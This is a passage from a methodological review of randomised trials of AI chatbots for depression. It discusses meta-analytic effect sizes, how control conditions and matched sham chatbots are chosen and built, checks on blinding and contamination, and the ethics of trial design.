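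Generative chatbots have a less certain advantage. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 20 trials, which found an advantage of 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41). When the reviewers used a stricter method, which allows for uncertainty about how much the trials really differ, the interval widened to between −0.04 and 0.46. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of method and reports an average of 0.46 from 11 trials (−0.10 to 1.02).

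These reviews don't confirm one another as much as they seem to, because they share many trials. All ten of Yuan and colleagues' trials are also in Sohn and colleagues' list. Part of the disagreement about the average comes from the reviewers' own choices, including how they calculated effect sizes. Sohn and colleagues compared final scores and divided by the spread of those scores. Gong and colleagues compared changes in score, and where a trial didn't report how widely the changes varied, they estimated it by assuming a correlation of 0.85 between first and last scores. With that correlation, the standard deviation of the changes is

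SD × √(2 × (1 − 0.85)) ≈ 0.55 × SD

A 1.5-point advantage on a scale with an SD of 5 then gives an effect size of 0.30 by the first method and 0.55 by the second. The difference in method could explain most of the gap between the two reviews, though Gong and colleagues also excluded people without symptoms, who have little room to improve.

The averages also conceal large differences between trials. Gong and colleagues' prediction interval for a new setting runs from 1.23 in favour of the chatbot to 0.13 in favour of the control. The intervals from Yuan and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues also include zero. Gong and colleagues' interval excluded zero once they dropped the five trials that fitted worst. They took this as a sign of more consistent benefits, although removing the results that disagree always makes the rest look more consistent.

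### Results by type of control

Three of the reviews published separate estimates for different controls.

| Review | Control | Trials | Chatbot's advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Waiting list | 3 | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) |
| Shao and colleagues | Another chatbot | 2 | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) |
| Gong and colleagues | Passive | 12 | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69) |
| Gong and colleagues | Active | 15 | 0.60 (0.35 to 0.85) |
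| Yuan and colleagues | Waiting list | 3 | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Usual care | 2 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.39) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Book | 5 | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.76) |

Only Shao and colleagues' results are in the expected order, but they are also the easiest to read too much into, because no tool was tested against both comparators. The waiting-list trials tested Kai, a stress-management coach called MISHA and the Japanese chatbot based on the Unified Protocol, while both trials against another chatbot compared MYLO with ELIZA. The results may differ because MYLO is a weaker tool rather than because of the comparator. The interval for the MYLO trials is also wide enough to include an advantage of 0.41, so MYLO might beat ELIZA by as much as the other tools beat a waiting list.

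Sohn and colleagues grouped their trials by type of control: waiting list or assessment only, information or attention, and other active treatments. They found no significant difference between the three groups.

### Why books seemed easier to beat than waiting lists

Yuan and colleagues' result is the strangest, because a book should help at least as much as waiting for a chatbot. The difference between their three types of control was statistically significant (p = 0.024).

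Differences among the three waiting-list trials explain much of the puzzle. The largest, with 487 health workers in Malawi, found an advantage of only 0.07 and carries about 60% of the weight in the waiting-list estimate. The published figures imply advantages of about 0.2 in the trial of Chinese adults and about 1.0 in the trial of Americans with irritable bowel syndrome. The narrow interval around 0.19 is justified only if all three trials measured the same effect, and they obviously didn't. For their overall average, Yuan and colleagues used a model that allows for real differences between trials and so gives small trials more weight. A rough recalculation with that kind of model puts the waiting-list advantage at about 0.4, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.8, which isn't clearly different from the 0.53 for books.

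The trials also differed in ways other than their controls. Four of the five book trials tested students or other young adults with symptoms, and those four were the only trials in the review's category of young participants. The advantage was 0.58 in young participants and 0.17 in older ones, about the same contrast as between books and waiting lists. One of the book trials also ran for 16 weeks, twice as long as any other trial in the review, and found an advantage of 0.95. These ten trials can't show whether the difference came from the control, the participants' age or something else the trials had in common.

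A book may also be a weaker control than it seems, especially if it only gives facts about depression. Yuan and colleagues suggest that books are the more active comparator because they can offer structured self-help. If so, chatbots should have had a smaller advantage over books, but they had a larger one.

### The same control under different names

Reviewers can't measure how the type of control affects trial results if they don't agree on how to classify controls. Gong and colleagues count the e-book in the Tess trial as an active control, while Shao and colleagues group it with waiting lists as a low-intensity control. Gong and colleagues also count usual care as active, although it can amount to no treatment. Their active category therefore includes some of the weakest controls as well as some of the strongest, which would tend to hide any difference between active and passive controls.

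Many reviews combine different controls in their headline figure. Tieu and colleagues list the comparators in one meta-analysis of 18 trials, which found an average advantage of 0.26. Five trials used waiting lists, four used books, two used usual care and two used no treatment. The others used bibliotherapy, an internet source, information only, daily mood ratings and therapy in virtual reality. The 0.26 is therefore an average advantage over a mix of controls, which doesn't correspond to a choice any person would face.

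Reviewers also disagree about whether a trial's participants were a clinical sample. One trial gave Woebot to women who had recently had a baby. Sohn and colleagues describe them as the general postpartum population and class the trial as non-clinical, while Yuan and colleagues describe them as clinically diagnosed. When there are only a few trials in each category, a comparison of clinical with non-clinical samples will depend on how reviewers classify trials like this one.

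### A non-significant difference between subgroups

Sohn and colleagues found no significant association between the type of control and the size of the effect. This isn't evidence that the control doesn't matter, because their analysis could easily have missed a difference as large as the one between waiting lists and usual care in psychotherapy trials, which is about 0.3.

The published interval is enough for a rough check. Sohn and colleagues' average has a standard error of about 0.07. With 38 trials of similar weight, that implies that single results varied around the average with a standard deviation of about

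0.07 × √38 ≈ 0.44

If the trials were divided evenly among the three types of control, each type would have about 13, and the standard error of the difference between two types would be

0.44 × √(1/13 + 1/13) ≈ 0.17

A true difference of 0.3 would then produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time. For the reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would have to be nearly 0.5, which is more than the average benefit of a chatbot. An uneven division would lower these chances.

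Gong and colleagues' result has a narrower interval. The advantage over active controls was 0.11 larger than the advantage over passive ones (p = 0.46), with a 95% interval from about 0.18 smaller to 0.40 larger. Taken at face value, that makes it unlikely that the advantage over passive controls is 0.3 larger, the expected direction. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that researchers who used active controls also tested better tools or recruited people who were easier to help. For anxiety, the same review found the expected order, with an advantage of 0.28 over passive controls and 0.18 over active ones (p = 0.37). If the type of control were the main difference between these trials, it would be odd for it to have opposite effects on two outcomes that usually change together.

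The mistake of treating a non-significant difference as equivalence also appears in discussions of the technology. Yesil warns health systems against paying more for language models when simpler rule-based chatbots do equally well. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds, but they had only a handful of trials of generative chatbots and attribute the result partly to a possible lack of statistical power.

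### Comparing controls within one trial

Trials with three groups avoid most of these problems. If chance assigns people to a tool, a waiting list or an active control, then

benefit over waiting list − benefit over active control = improvement with active control − improvement on waiting list

The tool's own result cancels out, leaving a randomised comparison of the two controls. Participants in both groups come from the same population and answer the same questionnaires over the same months.

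Comparing two kinds of control within one trial also takes surprisingly few people. With n people in each control group, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/n), so about 65 in each group would give the same precision as the comparison between subgroups of Sohn and colleagues' 38 trials. The ChatMind trial was smaller but still showed the pattern, with an advantage for ChatMind on the PHQ-9 of 0.47 over assessment only and 0.03 over ChatGPT. The difference between those two figures can't be due to different participants or a different tool. One trial covers only one kind of active control in one population, so a general estimate would need several trials.

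Some trials randomised people to more than one type of control, but the reviews mostly discard the comparison between those controls. Yuan and colleagues excluded controls that used AI chatbots, so they kept only the e-book group from the XiaoE trial and dropped the general chatbot. Shao and colleagues took only the waiting-list comparison from the four-group Japanese trial and left out the group that just chatted. Gong and colleagues used the group most relevant to their question or combined several groups into one. These are normal ways to avoid counting anyone twice, and they are reasonable for estimating an average effect, but they remove the only randomised evidence in the reviews about the effect of the comparator.

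### Larger effects in clinical samples

Sohn and colleagues found one significant moderator, the clinical status of the sample. The advantage was 0.64 in clinical samples (0.20 to 1.09), 0.34 in people with milder symptoms (0.13 to 0.55) and 0.07 in non-clinical samples (−0.01 to 0.15). They caution that the larger benefit in clinical samples may partly reflect regression to the mean.

That would be a good explanation for larger improvements within the chatbot groups. It is a poor explanation for the differences between randomised groups that Sohn and colleagues pooled, because the expected fall is the same in both groups. Any chance differences at the start are as likely to favour the control group as the chatbot group.

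Eight of the ten clinical trials selected people for a condition other than depression, such as insomnia, diabetes, panic disorder, Parkinson's disease or chronic pain. People who join a trial because of diabetes weren't chosen at a time when their mood was unusually low, so there is little reason to expect their depression scores to regress much toward the mean.

Sohn and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that people with low scores have little room to improve. Suppose a chatbot lowers everyone's PHQ-9 score by 15% more than the control does. The extra improvement is 2.4 points for someone who starts at 16 and 0.6 points for someone who starts at 4. With an SD of 5, these are effects of 0.48 and 0.12, although the proportional benefit is the same.

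Trial size might also explain why the effects look larger in clinical groups. According to the sample sizes in Sohn and colleagues' table, the median clinical trial had 64 participants, compared with 83 in the trials of people with milder symptoms and about 200 in the non-clinical trials that measured depression. Across these three groups, the effects get smaller as the trials get larger. If small trials with disappointing results tended to go unpublished, this pattern would appear even if chatbots helped all three groups equally. Yuan and colleagues' smaller review found no significant difference between the advantage in clinical samples (0.34) and the advantage in people with milder symptoms (0.23).

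### Missing trials and biased ratings

Reviewers use Egger's test to look for signs of unpublished trials. It checks whether small trials report larger effects than big ones. The test was positive for depression in Sohn and colleagues' review (p = 0.002) and in Yuan and colleagues' (p = 0.031), but not in Gong and colleagues' (p = 0.34). A positive result can have causes other than unpublished trials, and the test is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do.

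Missing trials would distort comparisons between controls as well as the average. The book trials in Yuan and colleagues' review had about 31 people per group, so an effect had to be around 0.5 to reach statistical significance, whereas 0.18 was enough in the Malawi trial. If journals or researchers favour significant results, published small trials will show large effects whatever the control group received. This can't fully explain the 0.53, because at least two of the five book trials were published without a significant result.

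Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to have a high risk of bias. The most common problem was that participants rated their own symptoms, usually knowing which group they were in. In the generative-AI review that Yesil summarises, 14 of 20 trials had a high risk of bias and two had a low risk. For depression, Gong and colleagues used an older rating tool and rated 13 of 27 trials as high-risk and four as low-risk.

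Because nearly every trial is in the same category, these ratings do little to show how much bias there is. The four low-risk trials in Gong and colleagues' analysis had the largest average effect, 0.78, though the difference between risk categories wasn't significant. Self-ratings are also probably a bigger problem with some controls than with others. People on a waiting list know they have received nothing, while people given a believable alternative may be as hopeful as the chatbot's users, and as polite to the researchers. Giving both kinds of trial the same "high risk" label hides this difference.

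The evidence on harm is even weaker. Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 trials reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. Without such data from both groups, a meta-analysis can't show whether more people get worse with a chatbot than in the control group.

### Apps, antidepressants and Therabot

Campbell, in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Linardon and colleagues of 176 trials of mental health apps in general. The effect size for depression was 0.28 overall and 0.38 for apps designed to treat it. The effect was larger, at 0.53 (0.33 to 0.74), for the roughly 5% of apps that had a chatbot.

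Campbell takes the last figure as one sign that chatbots may eventually outperform other apps. But nobody randomised people to apps with and without a chatbot, and the two sets of trials may have used different controls. An early average from a few trials can also be too high. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents* (2023) found 0.64 for AI chatbots in 15 trials. Sohn and colleagues' later average, from 38 trials of chatbots of all kinds, was 0.31, almost the same as for apps in general. For anxiety, the apps with a chatbot did slightly worse than apps overall (0.18 compared with 0.26). The Limbic trial tested the question much more directly by giving both groups the same exercises, and found that adding conversation made almost no difference to depression.

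Campbell also compares chatbots with antidepressants, which have an effect size of about 0.31. Therabot's was 0.85 after four weeks and 0.90 after eight, which Campbell describes as larger than the effects commonly reported for a widely used class of antidepressants. But the antidepressant figure is an advantage over a placebo pill, while Therabot's is an advantage over a waiting list. Kirsch and Sapirstein's rough estimates imply that a drug's advantage over no treatment is three times its advantage over placebo. An antidepressant compared with no treatment would then have an effect size of about 0.9, similar to Therabot's.

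## Choosing and building a control condition for an AI conversational tool

Researchers need to decide what they want to estimate before they choose a control, to avoid mismatched comparisons like the one between Therabot and antidepressants.

The choice of control for an AI conversational tool usually depends on which of three questions the trial is meant to answer. A health service or a person with low mood may want to know whether the tool is better than what people do now, and usual care is the right control for that. A sceptic may wonder whether the tool helps more than any engaging conversation would, which calls for a control chatbot that talks about something else. A developer who advertises a therapeutic method has to show that the method adds something, so the control should be the same tool without the method.

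An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health also advises researchers to choose the comparator that best serves the trial's main purpose (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*). The panel adds that researchers must also consider the comparator's limitations and any practical barriers to using it.

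*Control conditions for randomised trials of behavioural interventions in psychiatry* (2017) offers a framework for choosing a control, based partly on the stage of research and the risk to patients. Enck and Zipfel, who helped to develop it, explain that researchers should prefer a waiting list or usual care when taking part is risky, because these controls tend to produce larger differences between groups and so require fewer participants. When the risk is low, researchers can use stricter controls, such as an active treatment.

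Lutz and colleagues would allow weaker controls for low-risk products. All but one of them worked for Click Therapeutics, which makes such products. Their recommendation seems to be the opposite of the 2017 framework's, but it is based on the risks of the product itself, while the framework's is based on the risks to people in the trial. A companion tool for people with severe depression is risky in both ways. Its developers could start with a small, closely supervised comparison with usual care, then run a stricter trial before releasing it widely.

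### Eleven types of control

*Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts the controls in trials of health apps into 11 types. Its decision tree starts with whether the researchers intend the control to be therapeutic. If not, the type depends on how intensive the control is. If so, the type depends on whether the control is digital, whether both groups get it and how strong a treatment it is. The paper also grades the strength of each comparison from Class V (weakest) to Class I (strongest). The table lists the types in plain words, with invented examples for a chatbot that treats low mood.

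| Type of control | Example | What the trial can show about the tool | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | A waiting list | Its effect beyond the passage of time | V |
| Minimal placebo | An app for making lists | Its effect beyond a little attention and hope | IV |
| Active placebo | Equally long chats about films | Its effect beyond time, attention and hope | III |
| Minimal usual care, given to both groups | A list of local therapists | What it adds to very little care | IV |
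| Active usual care, given to both groups | Antidepressants | What it adds to a real treatment | III |
| Minimal digital treatment | An app with facts about depression | Whether it beats a weaker digital treatment | III |
| Dismantling | The tool without its exercises | What the exercises contribute | I, for the exercises |
| Additive | The tool before the developer adds a memory | What the memory contributes | I, for the memory |
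| Comparable digital treatment | Another therapy chatbot | Whether it beats a serious rival | I |
| Other non-digital treatment | A weekend retreat | How it compares with a less established treatment | II |
| Frontline non-digital treatment | CBT with a therapist | How it compares with the best available care | I |

The scheme helps researchers describe what they did, but its classes are a poor guide to how good a trial is. For example, a friendly chatbot without exercises is an active placebo if its designers don't expect friendly talk to help, which makes the comparison Class III. If they do expect it to help, the chatbot is a dismantling control and the comparison is Class I for the exercises, even though the software, participants and results could be identical.

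Goldberg and colleagues recognise that the boundaries between types of control are unclear. A dismantling control may have lost everything therapeutic, in which case "active placebo" would describe it better. One team might call daily mood tracking a minimal treatment, while another calls it a placebo or no treatment. Goldberg and colleagues also want researchers to show that their matching worked. If people hardly use a supposedly active placebo, or don't believe in it, it should count as a minimal placebo or no treatment.

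The scheme also groups waiting lists with all other no-treatment controls. This hides the possibility that people do worse when they are waiting for something, so a trial report should state what the control group expected to receive later.

Nobody has yet surveyed which controls researchers use in trials of language-model chatbots. Druart has published a protocol for a review that would do this across mental health, chronic disease and lifestyle change. The reviewers will search five databases for studies published since January 2023, including studies with no control group. For each study, they will record the type of control, the reason for choosing it, and who knew which group participants were in. They will also judge whether the control suits the study's stated aim. They expect many controls to be loosely defined, poorly justified and badly matched to the chatbot.

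The review protocol came out in March 2026, before the reviewers had begun full screening. They plan to compare how often trials with different controls report a positive result. That comparison will be hard to interpret, because a trial's chance of finding a significant result depends on its size as well as on how much the tool helps. The review should be much more informative about how researchers choose and describe their controls.

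### Building a matched chatbot

To test a therapeutic method, researchers need a second chatbot that is as similar to the tool as possible but lacks that method. Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues (2023) worked with 64 experts to develop *Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions*. Their general rule is that a control should replicate as many components of the treatment as possible, apart from those the trial aims to study. The guidance covers psychological and self-management therapies but not devices, although the rule works well for software too.

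The first step is to write down how the tool is supposed to improve mood and which of its parts are thought to produce that effect. For a CBT chatbot, the list might include examining gloomy thoughts, planning enjoyable activities and setting homework. Without such a list, researchers can't decide what the control should leave out or check later whether it did.

The researchers should then keep everything else the same in both chatbots. Both should run on the same version of the same language model, because a better model could make one of them better at responding to what users say. They should have the same name, appearance, welcome message and technical support. If the supplier replaces the model during the trial, the researchers should switch both groups on the same day and record the date.

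Reminders need more care, because their wording can contain part of the treatment. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* (Gallegos, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes a control for KIOS, an app that supports people taking medication for opioid addiction. One of the real app's reminders suggests taking a slow, deep breath. The sham app's reminder only tells users that this is the reminder they set. A matched chatbot can send reminders at the same times as the tool but leave the techniques out of their text.

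Researchers can invite both groups to talk for the same number of minutes, but they can't make them do it and probably shouldn't try too hard. If the exercises give people a reason to come back, the extra use is one of the ways the exercises help, and forcing both groups to use their chatbots equally would hide that benefit. It makes more sense to match what each group is offered and record how much of it they use.

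The two chatbots should have identical safety responses. If a user mentions suicide, both should detect it equally well, give the same emergency contacts and alert the same people. A control with weaker safeguards would put its users at risk and add another difference between the groups.

### Deciding what to remove

The control can then leave out one feature of the tool. The table shows four options for a companion tool that uses a therapeutic method, talks about personal matters, remembers earlier conversations and has a warm manner.

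| What the control leaves out | What its users get | What the comparison estimates | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic techniques | Supportive talk about their troubles | The effect of the techniques | The model may use techniques anyway |
| Personal topics | Talk about films, cooking or the news | The effect of the techniques and of talking about oneself | Users may not expect it to help |
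| Memory | The full tool, starting afresh each time | The effect of being remembered | Users may get tired of repeating themselves |
| Warmth | The full tool in a plainer tone | The effect of warmth | Users may give up sooner |

Removing several components from the control at once makes the result harder to interpret. In a trial of SHUTi, a program for insomnia, the control lacked both the main CBT content and the program's suggested sleeping times. Lutz and colleagues point out that either or both could explain the difference between the groups. Software companies often use A/B testing, giving different users slightly different versions of a product to see which works better. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* includes it among the control options for health apps.

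Face-to-face research has a precedent for a control that keeps the supportive talk. *Breathing control training as a treatment for functional seizures (BREATHS trial)*, a trial protocol, describes a control called Befriending, in which a clinician has friendly, supportive, non-directive conversations with the participant. The same physiotherapists deliver Befriending and the treatment on the same schedule, and Befriending has its own manual. According to the protocol, Befriending matches treatments for expectancy and enjoyment but has no specific benefit on most outcomes. A chatbot version would be a good control for a CBT tool but a bad one for a companion tool that is supposed to work by befriending people.

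A control group that talks to the AI only about non-personal topics gives a stricter test of whether the topic of conversation matters. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025), a commentary on the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, recommends this kind of control. The reference group in the trial's analysis could talk about anything, including their feelings, so Ophir and colleagues think the group with non-personal topics would have made a better placebo. They argue against a waiting list because it can't separate the effect of personal conversation from the effect of talking to an AI at all.

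Impersonal conversation may also affect mood. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed policy with a chatbot ended up with slightly better emotional health than people who discussed their feelings. A chat about cooking might also lead someone with low mood to cook a proper meal. Dull topics would avoid this, but users might stop talking or realise that they are in the control group.

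### Checking the conversations

A scripted control can deliver only what its designers wrote, but a language model may offer a breathing exercise to anyone who mentions stress, even if its instructions forbid this. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, people who had only talked about hobbies still received advice, and most of them followed it. Researchers therefore need to read what the control chatbot wrote.

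Researchers could draw random sessions from both groups, remove anything that identifies the group, and have two people mark which of the listed techniques appear. They should check the tool's sessions as well as the control's, because if the tool rarely delivers its method, a finding of no difference is weak evidence about whether the method works.

Suppose the raters find techniques in 90% of the tool's sessions and 20% of the control's. The groups then differ by 70 percentage points, instead of the 90 they would differ by if the control sessions contained no techniques. If the benefit is proportional to the number of sessions with techniques, the difference in benefit between the groups will be only about 78% of what it would have been with a technique-free control.

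Raters need a fairly large sample to rule out rare leaks. If they find no techniques in 300 random control sessions, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. An automatic classifier could screen the remaining sessions, as long as people check its accuracy on a sample. Most of this work belongs in a pilot, when the researchers can still rewrite the control's instructions without changing the comparison partway through the trial.

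### Piloting whether people believe in it

Gallegos and colleagues tested a sham version of the KIOS app before using it in a trial. The sham kept the real app's colours, buttons and layout but replaced the personal guidance with facts about drugs and true-or-false questions. They gave it for four weeks to 21 people in treatment for opioid addiction. They had decided beforehand that the sham would be suitable if users believed it was a real intervention and didn't improve in depression or quality of life.

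The researchers concluded that the control condition was both credible and inactive. Of the 20 people interviewed, 19 believed they had been using a real intervention. Average PHQ-9 scores did not change significantly, going from 10.7 to 11.8 (p = 0.50).

Both results offer limited reassurance. With 21 people, the p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly a 2-point improvement to a 4-point worsening, so the sham might have helped noticeably. The study also had no untreated group to show how scores would have changed without the sham. As for belief, the researchers had told participants that the study was about using an app with information on addiction, so they had no reason to suspect a sham. People in a randomised trial may know that one group gets a control.

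Users can believe an app is real without expecting it to help. They gave the sham a satisfaction score of 91%, but most didn't think it would change their drug use. If the real KIOS makes people more hopeful than the sham does, its trial won't fully control for expectancy.

A better pilot would randomise a small number of people to the tool or the control and give them the same information as participants in the full trial. Both groups would rate how much they expect their chatbot to help, before and after using it. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues recommend measuring expectations at both points in the main trial too. The second rating matters because belief can fall quickly once people see what they have been given, as it did with the green-screen videos in Basel.

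### How sham apps fail

Jacqueline Lutz and Lindsay Ayearst have worked on close to a dozen sham apps between them and have advised several companies on designing such apps. In *Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics*, they describe two ways these designs go wrong.

Some shams turn out to be therapeutic. In a trial of a game for children with ADHD, the control was an engaging word game that made different mental demands. The researchers told parents that the study was comparing two experimental treatments, which should have kept expectations similar in both groups. The real game did better on the main outcome, a test of attention, but not on secondary measures of symptoms. Lutz and Ayearst suspect that regular, structured play without distractions helped the control group too. That is plausible, but the results could be the same if neither game affected symptoms.

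Other shams have too little content. In a schizophrenia trial, the control app showed little more than a timer. Afterwards, 38% of the sham group and 78% of the treatment group correctly guessed which app they had. Lutz and Ayearst call this substantial unblinding and also report that expectations differed between the groups.

These percentages need careful interpretation, because people in both groups may have tended to guess that they had the real app. If everyone had to choose one or the other, 62% of the sham group and 78% of the treatment group thought they had the real app, a gap of only 16 percentage points. If believing in the treatment improved a PHQ-9 score by 2 points, that gap would add about 0.3 points to the measured benefit. People may also have based their guesses on whether they had got better.

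Even the timer may have helped some users by drawing their attention away from hallucinations or reminding them to practise mindfulness. A sham can therefore be too minimal to convince people and still have some effect. Lutz and Ayearst conclude that there is little room to design a sham that avoids both problems, and that in some cases it may not be possible.

People in sham groups tend to improve. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, a meta-analysis, found a small-to-moderate fall in depressive symptoms among people given digital placebos, with large differences between trials. Improvement was related to the starting PHQ-9 score and to whether the trial was treating a psychiatric disorder. These are placebo responses, so they don't show that the shams themselves helped.

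### Whether every tool needs a sham-controlled trial

Lutz and Ayearst think regulators and researchers should put less weight on sham-controlled trials for low-risk digital treatments, though they don't oppose such trials in general. Designing and testing a sham can take months that a small company could have used to make its product more accessible. Companies that do the research may then struggle to reach patients, while untested apps spread freely. Lutz and Ayearst also argue that an app's structure and its ability to keep people interested are often part of how it works, so removing them would remove part of the treatment. They add that patients care whether they feel better, not how much better they feel than a placebo group.

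Charlotte Blease and Leo Druart disagree in their 2026 paper, *Difficulty is not an ethical exemption*. Druart also argues in the review protocol that poor controls, which can exaggerate or hide a benefit, carry substantial ethical risks because many people already use these chatbots.

The argument about patients' experience supports a comparison with usual care, but not a trial without a control group. Patients notice when they get better but, like the users in the Ash pilot, can't tell whether they would have got better anyway.

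The control should match the claim. If a company claims only that people do better with its tool, a good comparison with usual care is enough, and the engaging features count towards the benefit, as Lutz and Ayearst want. If the company claims that its CBT exercises cause the improvement, it needs to compare the tool with a version that lacks them, even if that is inconvenient.

Building a control also probably takes less work for a language-model tool than for the apps that Lutz and Ayearst describe. Researchers can often make a second chatbot by giving the same model different instructions, and then spend most of their effort on checking its conversations. The case for relaxing the standard is also weaker because a generative chatbot that talks to depressed people every night is hard to describe as low-risk.

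### A trial with three groups

When a trial has to answer more than one of these questions, Lutz and colleagues suggest adding a third group on a waiting list or usual care, particularly if the sham may have effects of its own. For a companion tool with CBT exercises, the three groups would be the tool, a matched chatbot without the exercises, and usual care. Participants in all three groups keep any other help they have and answer the same questionnaires on the same days.

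In the invented example from the beginning, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6 points with the tool, 5 with the matched chatbot and 3.5 with usual care. If all three groups came from one trial, the comparisons would be as follows.

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and usual care | 2.5 points | What offering the tool adds to people's present help |
| Matched chatbot and usual care | 1.5 points | What conversation, hope and routine add to that help |
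| Tool and matched chatbot | 1 point | What the exercises add to the conversation |

The second and third differences add up to the first, so the trial divides the tool's total benefit into two parts.

If both chatbots did equally well and clearly beat usual care, the developer could drop the exercises and still help people. If neither chatbot beat usual care, there would be no benefit to explain.

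The usual-care group also guards against a bad control. Suppose scores fell by 4 points with the tool, 2 with the matched chatbot and 4 with usual care. A trial with only the two chatbots would seem to show that the exercises had a 2-point benefit. But the tool would be no better than usual care, and the matched chatbot would be worse, perhaps because it annoyed people. The usual-care group can also reveal harms that both chatbots share, such as keeping people up late at night, which comparing the two chatbots wouldn't show.

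The two chatbot groups don't have to know which version they have, but people in usual care will know they have no chatbot. They will probably mind less if the study was advertised as a test of different ways to help with low mood rather than as a test of a new AI companion.

The researchers must also decide whether to offer the usual-care group the tool afterwards. If they promise it at the start, they create a waiting list, as Kuta and colleagues did in the ChatMind trial. Paying every participant the same amount would reward them for taking part without giving them something to wait for.

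A three-group trial costs more than a two-group trial, and the comparison between the chatbots usually needs the most people because the expected difference is smallest. If the budget covers only two groups, researchers should choose them based on the decision the trial has to inform. A trial that divides too few people among three groups may not answer any of its questions.

### When the control group already has a chatbot

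Researchers who withhold their own tool from a control group can't stop its members from using other chatbots. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. The 37% of UK adults who had used such tools for emotional or mental health support could have done so at any time, so the share who do so during any particular eight weeks will be lower. But people who volunteer for a chatbot trial because they feel low are probably more likely than average to try one.

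Suppose a tool improves PHQ-9 scores by 3 points more than having no chatbot, and a general assistant improves them by 2. If 40% of the usual-care group talk to a general assistant about their mood, that group's average improves by an extra 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. The tool's measured advantage would be 2.2 points instead of 3. This assumes that the tool's own users get no extra benefit from other chatbots.

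Whether this is a problem depends on the question. A health service considering the tool now should want the 2.2 figure, because its patients can also talk to a general assistant, so other chatbots are part of usual care for this purpose. But 2.2 is too low for a researcher who wants to know whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one.

The same thing can happen in a trial of a therapeutic method. Someone given the matched chatbot can ask ChatGPT for the CBT exercises that the control was supposed to leave out. People can also share accounts with friends in another group. In the Limbic trial, nine people in the workbook group also used the app.

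A ban on other chatbots, like the one in the ChatMind trial, may reduce the problem, but it is hard to enforce and means that people who feel low must give up something they may find useful. Measuring other chatbot use is usually better. Researchers can ask all groups, at the start and at every follow-up, which assistants they have used, how often, and whether they talked about their mood.

They should keep asking because habits change quickly. Druart cites a survey in which 10% of Australians had asked ChatGPT about their health by early 2025, and 40% of the others said they would do so within six months. Usual care may therefore change during a two-year trial. Randomising people to all groups throughout the trial keeps the comparison fair, but the result will still be an average over changing conditions.

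Excluding control participants who used another chatbot would be a mistake. They may be the people who felt worst or were most determined to get better, and without them the groups would no longer be comparable.

### Waiting, honesty and crises

Effective treatments for depression exist, which limits what researchers can ask of a control group. An article in the James Lind Library argues that it is unethical to expect trial participants to forgo care known to help. *New pharmacotherapies for the erythropoietic protoporphyrias*, a paper on trials for another disease, cites the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics. Where a treatment already exists, the declaration allows a placebo group only with "compelling and scientifically sound methodological justifications".

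A trial that adds a chatbot to people's usual care can meet these standards fairly easily, because nobody has to stop taking medication or seeing a therapist. But usual care may mean no care at all. Goldberg and colleagues warn that a no-treatment control may be inappropriate where services are poor or participants are vulnerable, and suggest at least giving people links to free resources. The comparison stays fair if all groups get the same links.

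Researchers who use a control chatbot must decide what to tell participants about it. In most drug trials, participants know that they may get a placebo but not whether they did. In many trials of digital treatments, participants are told only that they will get one of two programmes, not which one the researchers expect to work. Lutz and colleagues found that reports often left these instructions unclear, and that none of the 14 trials they reviewed reported checking whether participants had guessed their group.

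Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues advise against the word "sham", partly because the patients they consulted thought it could undermine trust. They prefer to explain plainly that the control is the same as the treatment except for one component, which the trial is testing. This explanation suits a matched chatbot because it is true and doesn't reveal which version someone has. The researchers can explain the difference in full at the end, as the KIOS team did.

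Describing a chatbot about films as a treatment for depression would be harder to defend, as would not telling participants who reads their conversations. If researchers plan to check transcripts, participants have to know before they confide in the chatbot.

Some people will also become attached to the control. Many users of the KIOS sham wanted to keep it after the study, and someone who has talked to a friendly chatbot every night may miss it. Researchers should tell participants at the start when their access will end. Near the end, both chatbots should remind them and suggest other places to find support.

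Suicidal thoughts will come up in every group of any sizeable trial of depressed people. Druart cites OpenAI's October 2025 announcement that 1.2 million users a week told ChatGPT about such thoughts. Chatbot conversations may reveal a crisis within minutes, but researchers may not learn of one in the usual-care group until the next questionnaire.

If staff phone every chatbot user who mentions suicide, the chatbot groups get more human help than the usual-care group, which is unfair and biases the trial. The chatbot groups will also appear to have more crises, because more of their crises are detected. One solution is to give everyone the same emergency contacts and a way to reach the study team, and to base routine follow-up calls on the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death and self-harm. Staff must still respond when a chatbot detects an emergency, but when they compare harms between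 groups, they should count only events they looked for in the same way in every group.

### What regulators have accepted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't required the same control for every digital treatment. In 2018 it authorised reSET-O, an app for people in treatment for opioid addiction, after a trial against usual care. It also cleared Parallel, a CBT program for irritable bowel syndrome, mainly on a comparison with usual care, in a trial whose third group received CBT by telephone. None of the products that Lutz and colleagues found in waiting-list trials had FDA clearance by 2022.

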